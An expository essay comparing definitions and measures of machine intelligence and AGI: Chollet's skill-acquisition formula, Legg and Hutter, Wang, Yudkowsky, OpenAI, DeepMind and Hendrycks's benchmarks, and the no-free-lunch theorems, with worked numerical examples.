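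Chollet's ladder has no unit for the distance between its steps. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) used Sudoku-like puzzles to build a finer scale. They tested a small model on new puzzles with familiar sets of rules, new combinations of familiar rules, pairs of rules that had never occurred together, and rules missing from its training. The model received either a symbolic description of the rules or two solved examples. On new combinations of familiar rules, it solved 99% of puzzles with the description and 95% with the examples. But when a rule was missing from training and its components had never occurred together, the model did worse with the description than with no information at all, while the examples still helped. Success at one degree of novelty therefore predicted success at the next poorly. All of these tests are low on Chollet's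 ladder, because the researchers had written every rule in advance.

A test of broad or extreme generalisation has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. In Chollet's account, one way to apply this condition is to treat the developers as part of the system, so that whatever they knew counts as the system's knowledge. New levels of a familiar game don't meet the condition if the developers have the program that generates the levels, because they can use it to produce unlimited practice material. People pass a similar test, with evolution in place of the developers, because they can learn linear algebra, which nothing in their evolutionary history specifically prepared them for.

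### The formula, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. His formal definition separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. For a game-playing AI, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the skill program is the trained network that plays the game.

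During training, the system produces a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns feedback. The system then updates itself and produces a new program. The whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback is a curriculum, C. When training ends, the examiner freezes the last program and tests it on further situations. Its average result is its skill. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of the system is

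I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill.

The formula averages over the scope, a set of tasks that the examiner cares about and the system can learn. Two systems can be compared only over a scope that both can learn. The threshold θ is the skill at which a program counts as having solved the task, and ω is the value the examiner places on solving it. Another version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. The term p(C) is the probability that training follows a particular curriculum C. Failed curricula add nothing to the sum, so a system that reaches the threshold in only half of its training runs gets half the credit.

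The other three terms are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities. S is the shortest program that reaches the threshold, and K(S) is its complexity. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x as input. If x contains everything needed to write S, K(S | x) is close to zero.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after the best summary of the training:

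GD = K(S | S_train, A₀) / K(S),

where S_train is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and A₀ is the system before training. Including A₀ makes the ratio sensitive to what the developers built in. Chollet's wording describes GD as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the share left unexplained. The formula is the version that makes sense, because GD should be zero when the training solution already works in the test.

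Suppose the task is to label points on a line as true or false. The training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest programs that fit them labels a number true only if it is positive. This program fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The short program leaves out the positions of the training points because they weren't needed to fit the training data, and anyone who started from it would have to add them back. Chollet concludes that a system which always picks the simplest program consistent with its data can succeed only at tasks with zero generalisation difficulty.

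Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S).

Chollet counts only knowledge relevant to the task as part of a learner's priors, so adding an encyclopedia of botany to a chess learner would barely change its priors for chess.

Experience adds up the relevant new information that the system receives at each step t:

E = (1 / K(S)) · Σ [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)], summed over the steps of training,

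where Aₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then. Repetition adds nothing if the system has already absorbed the information. If a fast learner takes in all it needs from the first ten steps of a curriculum, the remaining ninety don't count as experience. For a slow learner that needs all hundred, they all count.

### Two equally skilled systems

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems both reach the threshold every time they train, and the examiner sets ω · θ to 1.

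| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 300 bits, or 0.3 |
| Experience, E | 300 bits, or 0.3 | 600 bits, or 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 600 bits, or 0.6 | 600 bits, or 0.6 |
| Score, GD / (P + E) | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 |

The two finished programs may perform this task equally well, but the second system is less intelligent by Chollet's measure because it started closer to the solution and still needed twice as much information to reach it. If both systems had to learn another task with the same small amount of help, the first would probably do better.

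Priors can lower a score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator, because GD can't exceed 1 − P. If a system starts with half the solution, its GD can be at most one half. A system that contains the whole solution before training has a GD of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

### Core knowledge

Although the formula can in principle compare systems with different priors, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar ones, because he thinks priors would be too hard to measure fully. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach the same skill threshold.

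The shared priors have to be human if the comparison is with people. Chollet takes them from the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world. They expect objects to hold together, keep existing and affect one another only by contact. They see some objects as agents that pursue goals. They can also compare and add small numbers, and they have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside.

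Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are built on these assumptions, so they use no words, arrows or pictures of cats, since a test-taker would have to learn what those mean. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, points out in its guide *ARC-AGI Series* that questions in English would favour people who know English and models trained on large amounts of text.

Core knowledge may not be strictly innate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that children typically acquire it before the age of four. Either way, whatever a person learned before the test counts as a prior, and a fair comparison requires only that the other system has it too.

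A more serious difficulty concerns assumptions about how to learn, such as expecting the world to have causes and a modular structure. Chollet does not want to control for these, because they are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. But A₀ in the formula includes the learning procedure as well as stored knowledge. If a good learning procedure makes the solution shorter to specify, it raises P and can lower the score. Chollet concedes that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective, so the verbal definition and the formula may give different results for the same system.

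Because it relies on human priors and tasks, the measure is also not universal. Chollet accepts this and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some scope, and that human tasks are the only scope people can now assess meaningfully. Gangloff and Hůla reply that general intelligence need not be human-like, and that a test based on people could miss abilities beyond theirs. If an AI system could work out the chemistry of an unfamiliar protein from five measurements but couldn't see a patch of coloured squares as an object, it would score poorly on a core-knowledge test. That score would badly mislead anyone trying to predict the system's effects. The formula would allow an examiner to include chemistry in the scope, so the restriction comes from how Chollet recommends using it.

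*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers a related objection, that this approach ties general intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real gap. This is a good answer when a system fails, but it helps less when a system passes, because the system may have become good at that class of puzzle and little else. In 2019, Chollet acknowledged that nobody had yet shown success on the puzzles predicted success elsewhere.

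### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can compute GD, P or E exactly, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function stays within a fixed number of bits of the true values. The ratios also depend on the reference machine, or equivalently the programming language. Gurevich imagines a task for which the numerator of GD is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, giving a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

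A change of language may alter two systems' scores without altering their ranking. If a new language added 1,000 bits to every complexity in the worked example, GD would rise to 0.8, while all the values of P and E would halve. The scores would be 4.0 and about 1.78, with the first still 2.25 times the second. But a real change of language might add different amounts to different complexities, which could reverse the ranking. Even adding the same amount to each can alter an average over several tasks, because it affects tasks with short solutions more than those with long ones.

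Gurevich doubts that the formalism matters much to Chollet's approach. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and researchers usually take inspiration from this branch of mathematics rather than apply it literally. Chollet makes modest claims for the definition, which is meant to give AI research a useful target. He hoped to estimate generalisation difficulty from how hard people find each task, but the first ARC puzzles came with no such estimates. In practice, an examiner can use the formula to decide what to control for, but not to calculate a number to report.

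The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. To answer that, someone would have to show that systems with high scores go on to learn other things quickly, not only produce a computable version of the formula.

### Priors in a model that has read the internet

A language model trained on much of the internet might be shown three solved examples of a puzzle. If the system under test is the trained model, its earlier training is part of its priors, and the three examples are its experience. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC puzzles, counts only the examples as experience. If the system is instead the untrained network and its training procedure, the internet text is experience too. The formula adds priors and experience together, which limits how much this choice affects the score. An examiner who left the text out of both would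 give the model a much higher score.

It is harder to work out how much of the text is relevant. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show that knowledge relevant to a situation can come from data that doesn't include it. They trained chess models on games in which no check occurred. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played top among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training. Checks were new to the first group, but its priors for dealing with them were evidently high.

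In another experiment, Marosi and Antal left the replies to check in the games but did not correct the models on them during training. Once they added these corrections, the models reached the required skill with at most 0.1–0.8% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% counting some preparatory steps. To test whether the models had become faster learners in general, the researchers also taught them an equally difficult rule with scrambled move labels. This took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule from the same starting point. Much of the saving was therefore specific to chess and came from learning the rest of the game. It also grew as the models improved.

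An examiner who counted only the restored examples would conclude that the later models were more efficient learners. By Chollet's formula, at least part of the improvement would be due to their priors. Filtering every example of a skill out of the training data would not solve this problem, because models can acquire the priors from the rest of the data.

Chollet avoids having to count priors by matching them across the systems being compared and excluding any system that has more than the test assumes. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every model trained on the internet, and so most of the systems that people now want to compare. The practical alternative is to write tasks for which such training should be of little use, though the chess results show how hard it is to be sure that a task meets this condition.

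### Slow learners and other kinds of efficiency

A system may learn slowly and still end up better than its rivals. Chen gives the example of two students, one of whom learns faster until both have mastered about 90% of the material, after which the other learns faster. Chollet compares systems at a fixed threshold of skill, so his definition ranks the students at any given threshold. But the first student may rank as more intelligent at a threshold of 80% and the second at 99%, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

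Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among current AI agents in *Agent Plasticity*. Their agents played games repeatedly and wrote notes, strategies and small programs to improve later attempts, while the underlying models stayed the same. Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest final level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved far more cheaply, gaining 298 percentage points per $1,000 compared with Fable's 57. On the harder of two chess settings, Sol rose from almost 0% to 36.9%, while Fable rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

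A definition based on efficiency favours Sol, though most people who needed a strong chess player would choose Fable. Both judgements are reasonable, because one concerns efficiency and the other skill. The result is only roughly parallel to Chollet's measure, since Singh and colleagues measured dollars, which depend on companies' prices, rather than information. The models' ranking also changed with the task. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Sol's score fell from about 570 to 420 as it gained experience. An average over a scope of tasks would hide such differences, so the choice of tasks matters as much here as it does for Legg and Hutter.

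A system that learns from little data may still use a lot of computing, time or energy, or take large risks. Chollet acknowledges this and suggests adding terms for these factors to his measure where they matter. In many settings, though, a system that learns from less data also uses less energy and runs fewer risks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a later version of the tests, measures efficiency only by the number of actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar game. This makes comparison with people straightforward, and it accounts for data and risk fairly well, because each action yields information and may do harm. It accounts for computing badly, because a system could simulate thousands of moves before each real one and still be rated highly efficient. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differ more than a thousandfold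 in cost efficiency.

Which kind of efficiency matters most depends on the purpose. A medical robot that learns by treating patients needs to avoid mistakes, even if that takes more computing, while a phone has plenty of data but needs to limit computing because its battery is small. Combining the different kinds into one score requires deciding how much extra computing is acceptable to save one action, and a different choice could change how systems rank.

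### What each measure holds fixed and what it rewards

| | Legg and Hutter | Chollet |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the score | An agent's behaviour | A system's conversion of information into skill |
| Tasks | All computable environments with capped total reward | Tasks that the examiner values and the system can learn |
| Weights | Greater for simpler environments | Set by the examiner, then multiplied by generalisation difficulty |
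| Performance | All reward, including reward earned while learning | Skill after training, at a fixed threshold in the main version |
| Priors | Not counted | Counted, or matched between systems |
| Experience | Matters only through reward lost while learning | Counted directly |
| Computing | Not counted | Not counted in the main formula |
| Range of scores | 0 to 1 | 0 upwards, with no fixed maximum |

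Legg and Hutter score every agent by what it achieves in the same environments, with weights set by the choice of reference machine. Chollet fixes the scope and the level of skill, and preferably the priors, and gives higher scores to systems that reach that level with less information. The giant lookup table that can come arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's scale would score almost nothing on Chollet's, because it contains its answers before training starts. A learner that began with very little prior knowledge and mastered a few difficult human tasks from a handful of examples could score very highly on Chollet's scale, but its universal intelligence might be low if those tasks took long programs to describe.

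The measures also treat simplicity differently. An agent that continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 raises its score on Legg and Hutter's measure but not on Chollet's. The shortest program that fits the first four numbers also gives the fifth, so the task has no generalisation difficulty.

AIXI also keeps longer programs that fit the data, so it can change its predictions when the shortest one fails. Chollet's criticism of learners that always choose the simplest program therefore doesn't apply to it.

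## Which other definitions are in use, and how do they judge the same systems?

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score or Chollet's exactly, and people who argue about whether an AI system is intelligent rarely try, using looser definitions instead. Some of these still centre on novelty but add something the two formulas leave out, such as a limit on thinking time. Others leave out learning and cover only what a system can do now. The same system can do well under one kind of definition and badly under the other.

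### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limit on how long an agent can compute. Pei Wang believes that intelligence is needed precisely because real systems do have such limits. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient if it has one but can't run it, usually for lack of time.

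Wang assumes that an intelligent system normally works under both shortages. It is finite, so it must ration its memory and computing. It works in real time, so new tasks arrive while it is busy with old ones, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. It is also open, so people may give it any task, including ones beyond its present skills.

Openness brings novelty into the definition. It also separates Wang's definition from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", which describes decisions made with limited knowledge and time, because limited knowledge can still be enough. For example, a tax program that accepts only standard returns has little knowledge, but always enough, because it rejects every return it can't handle. Wang's system has to respond to unusual returns too. Wang says the shortage of knowledge exists when the system starts work, even if it is gone by the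 end. This is his answer to the objection that any system that solves a problem must have had the knowledge to solve it.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean adjusting to past experience, whether or not the adjustment succeeds. A driver who takes a road because it has been clear every Monday has adapted, even if the road turns out to be closed. Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", like instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. Wang doesn't claim that intelligence is always better. A fixed routine is simpler and more efficient in an unchanging environment, and neither intelligence nor a routine works in a completely unpredictable one.

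Legg and Hutter argued that people don't judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows has an explicit or implicit time limit. He also says people don't usually call it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang adds that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it resemble an unlimited one. If so, AIXI may be a poor guide to how practical systems will behave, even much more powerful ones.

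Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes skill from learning. S(t) is a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which that ability changes. An ordinary program has a constant S, so S′ is zero. In standard machine learning, S′ is positive during training and falls towards zero as the system settles on its final behaviour. In a system that keeps adapting, S′ stays roughly constant. Wang thinks the everyday word "intelligence" is closer in meaning to S′ than to S.

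Suppose two systems both score 80 on a test after ten weeks, but one started at 80 and the other at 20. The first improved by an average of zero points a week and the second by six, but we can't see this difference from their final scores. Like Chollet, Wang thinks we can learn more from a single test of skill about people, who start from similar levels, than about computers.

Wang's proposal doesn't yield a natural unit of intelligence. S′ depends on the choice of test, and a system that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve. Wang accepts this and expects only comparisons, in which a system's "IQ" would be the percentage of its rivals it outranks. He sees an overlap with Chollet's definition but considers Chollet's puzzles too dependent on vision to compare systems with different senses.

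Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reply that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right. Judging a learner by its attempts is fair when it has bad luck, but a learner whose sensible adjustments hardly ever worked would be intelligent only in a limited sense.

### Hitting a small target

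Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, started from results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how unlikely it is that a random outcome would be at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The answer in bits is

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved).

Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. Someone who wants them in alphabetical order and puts them that way has hit a target of one in 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits. If they care only about which book comes first, the target is one in ten, or about 3.3 bits.

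The measure can compare systems with different preferences. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that average utility can't, because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged. Neither change affects the number of bits. Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts, because the real-life equivalent of an illegal chess move, such as lifting the opponent's queen off the board, may be clever.

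Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimisation power, measured in bits, is not enough by itself. The system must reach unlikely outcomes in many fields, including ones it wasn't made for, without using too many resources. Efficiency is part of his answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. By Yudkowsky's figures, natural selection had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments to produce living things, and he says human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do overwhelmingly better.

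It is unclear how to measure efficiency. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing by the resources used, then conceded that this was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization power from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second is probably better designed. He was prepared to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one system above another if it does better with the same resources but leaves some pairs unranked.

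A commenter raised a different problem with measuring success in bits. If the task is to write ten million binary digits that are all the same, only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Writing a music file of the same length that sounds nice counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, yet it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that a searcher who could only try random strings would find the first task harder, and that it looks easy to people because they see at once that a short program solves it. The reply is correct, but it implies that the number of bits measures how rare successful outcomes are, not how much thought it takes to reach one. The count also depends on how one weights the possible outcomes, much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine.

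In the later *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. Predicting is working out what will happen, and steering is acting so that a preferred outcome happens. They give no formula, and they say that they can't quantify the range of environments or challenges and that no mature theory of generality exists. After comparing six kinds of definition, Chen arrives at a similar pair of abilities, predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions.

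Yudkowsky and Soares assess generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. They imagine two people new to a town: Alice, who memorises the routes to the shops and her office, and Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid traffic, or even help plan the streets of another town. They see a similar difference between Deep Blue, which could play only chess, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. A variant of AlphaGo's method broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games.

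### Doing the work

AI companies mostly define AGI by results people can see. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, notes that such a system must cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and do it with little supervision. The definition doesn't require emotions, consciousness or human-like thinking. It also doesn't require learning, so a system that had every skill from the start would qualify.

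Whether a system meets this criterion depends on choices the criterion leaves open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists several for definitions of this type, including which humans the system has to beat, at which tasks and under what conditions. Another is how reliable the system has to be. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave no definition or test when he spoke of "the AGI era" at the model's launch in September 2026.

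*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a company's stake in whether AGI has been achieved makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, though it doesn't make the definition false. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, for example, once contained terms that depended on AGI being achieved. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced those terms with a fixed period.

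Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with five levels. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, so a superb chess program can get the top rating for performance and still be narrow. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it placed the leading language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and placed no public system at "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Wu reports that DeepMind has since divided the concept into ten cognitive dimensions for testing.

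### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also use ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that the work builds on DeepMind's paper by replacing its vague "wide range" of tasks with a list.

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence and underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones that tests can measure separately. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests for machines, leaving out physical skills. They gave each broad ability 10% of the total score and count a score of 100% as AGI.

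| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

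Novelty matters most for two of the ten abilities. On-the-spot reasoning is the ability to solve problems that habits and learned schemas can't solve alone. In one test, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on its answers. Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning and retain what is learned. GPT-5 scored zero on it. A system that scored zero on both abilities could still reach 80% overall.

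Developers could train a system for these tests too. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying types of task rather than fixed questions, so testers can write fresh items or use the best tests available at the time. But someone has to do the assessment by hand, which may help explain why scores for newer models are scarce. In August 2026 their website showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on the original scores. The 57% score therefore describes a model that is more than a year old.

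Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up, because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a total failure in one should drag down the rest. Fourati uses a family of averages that punish gaps to different degrees:

AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

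where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for each ability, out of 100%. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. A system with 90% in one ability and 10% in another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean (p = 0, by a separate formula) of 30% and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 18%. A system with 50% in both gets 50% every time. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58%, the total Fourati uses, to 24%.

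The objection is good, but the new numbers depend heavily on a single score of zero. One zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a replacement a million times smaller, the mean would be about 4%. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but by the same formula Fourati's measure would more than double. Most of the gap between 58% and 24% therefore comes from one missing ability. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on one of the ARC-AGI tests, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales may agree by chance. The ten separate scores show where a model falls short better than either total does.

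### Four systems compared

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, and not under DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' tests or Chollet's approach. The economic criterion was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers.

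Four simpler cases show more clearly where the definitions disagree. The first is a giant lookup table that holds a good answer to every request its makers foresaw in ordinary office work, and nothing else. The second, a game learner, can take up any board game and reach superhuman strength by playing millions of games against itself. The third is a language model whose weights no longer change, so it learns only within a conversation, and the fourth is a ten-year-old child. No supporter of these definitions has ranked the four, but the definitions imply roughly the following rankings, with 1 as the most intelligent.

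| Definition | Lookup table | Game learner | Language model | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Chollet (passable play at unfamiliar board games) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wang | Not intelligent | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Yudkowsky | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| OpenAI's criterion | 1 or 2 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

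The definitions disagree most about the lookup table. It scores well on OpenAI's criterion, which counts finished work, because it finishes a great deal. Chollet gives it no credit for answers it started with, and Wang gives it none because its ability never changes. Legg and Hutter would credit the answers but give them little weight, because office tasks take long programs to describe.

The table does well on one of Yudkowsky's two accounts and badly on the other. Measured in bits, it does well because it hits small targets all day, but it learns nothing and can't steer at all outside the office. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which also builds limited resources into its definition, denies that a large table is intelligent merely because it contains many states. It requires the stored contents to help the system act well, which this table's do, but it also requires the system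 to acquire and compress that knowledge itself. By contrast, Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, accepts systems that work by memorising, as long as they produce the right kind of output.

The game learner improves the most, from random moves to superhuman play, but it doesn't rank first under any definition. It does badly on OpenAI's criterion because hardly any paid work consists of board games. Wang would point out that it accepts only one kind of task and that its progress levels off. In Chollet's terms it is inefficient, because a child can play passably after a few games. But if the required standard were superhuman play, the game learner would rank above the child, who would never reach it. Chollet's formula may also rate the game learner higher than his verbal definition does. With unlimited computing, the best moves could be worked out from the rules alone, so the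 millions of practice games add little information in the mathematical sense.

The language model's ranking depends on where one draws its boundaries. Within a conversation, it can learn and use an invented word or a new rule, and it takes requests of any kind, as Wang's openness requires. When the conversation ends, the model is unchanged, which fits Wang's description of computation. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it little or no credit for long-term memory storage, but it would lose at most 10% of the total score. Ng discusses a model with fixed weights and no randomness in its output, and concludes that it can't learn but is intelligent in whatever it does well. For Chollet, the model's quick learning counts for less than the child's because the model has already read about so many games.

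Children are an awkward case for the performance definitions. Ten-year-olds can't outperform adults at most paid work or match a well-educated adult in knowledge and mathematics, so they would fail both tests, yet few people would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Supporters can answer that they are trying to identify when machines match adults, and that nobody needs such a test for children. This is a fair reply, but it means a system could fail the test and still be very good at handling novelty.

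### Why performance matters, and why learning does

The best argument for the performance definitions is that systems affect the world through what they do. If the lookup table answers every request that a team of clerks used to handle, the clerks may lose their jobs even though the table can't learn. A wrong answer does the same damage whether the system looked it up or calculated it. Performance is also easier to check than learning ability, because nobody has to work out what the system knew beforehand.

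The best argument for the learning definitions is that present performance is a poor guide to future performance. If the office changes its software, the table is useless until its makers rewrite it. The child can do almost none of the office's work today but may be able to do most of it in ten years. Ng calls what a system can do at a given time its "synchronic" capability and how well it moves on to new kinds of task its "diachronic" capability, and treats them as separate dimensions.

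The two kinds of definition lead to more similar judgments when the work keeps changing. Suppose a clerk receives 100 requests a day, including five of a kind nobody foresaw, and deals correctly with 98. The lookup table answers the 95 routine requests correctly and fails the other five. It is better than the clerk at everything its makers planned for, but it handles fewer requests correctly overall, 95 compared with the clerk's 98.

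## Can any system be generally intelligent?

Most of the definitions above assume that one system can do well across a wide range of tasks. The mathematical no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule this out, because they imply that no method of learning or searching does better on average than any other when every possible problem counts equally.

### The theorem and a three-bit example

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which concerns search. A search method looks for the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time, using the results so far to choose the next. A problem, f, assigns a value to each option. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

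Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible problem f,

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds the list of values d in its first m tries. If success depends only on the values found, every method has the same average success. Someone looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, by walking uphill than by walking downhill.

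Wolpert had already proved a similar result for prediction, and that result is easier to check by hand. Suppose all eight three-bit sequences are equally likely, and a predictor sees the first two bits and must guess the third.

| Sequence | Repeat the second bit | Say the opposite of the second bit | Always say 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 001 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
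| 010 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 011 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 101 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 110 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 111 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Any rule that predicts the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, because each pair of first bits can be followed by either 0 or 1. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any input it hasn't seen, each possible output is correct in exactly 1/k of those functions.

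The result applies even to methods that seem foolish. Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing which one best predicts held-back data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a scientist who runs the same test but picks the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does just as well on new cases as one who picks the method that did best.

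### Why regularities matter

The theorem depends on giving every problem the same weight. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.3, and the other six sequences share the remaining 0.4 equally. Repeating the second bit is then right about 73% of the time, and saying the opposite is right about 27% of the time. Wolpert and Macready say that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it meets.

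Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition. Neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce a jumble of cliffs unlike any real place.

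Real data in many fields have regularities of this kind. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured them by compression. Data drawn uniformly at random almost never compress well, because at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues, however, could compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned to predict new cases. A preference for simple patterns can therefore be useful in very different fields, which is what a general learner needs.

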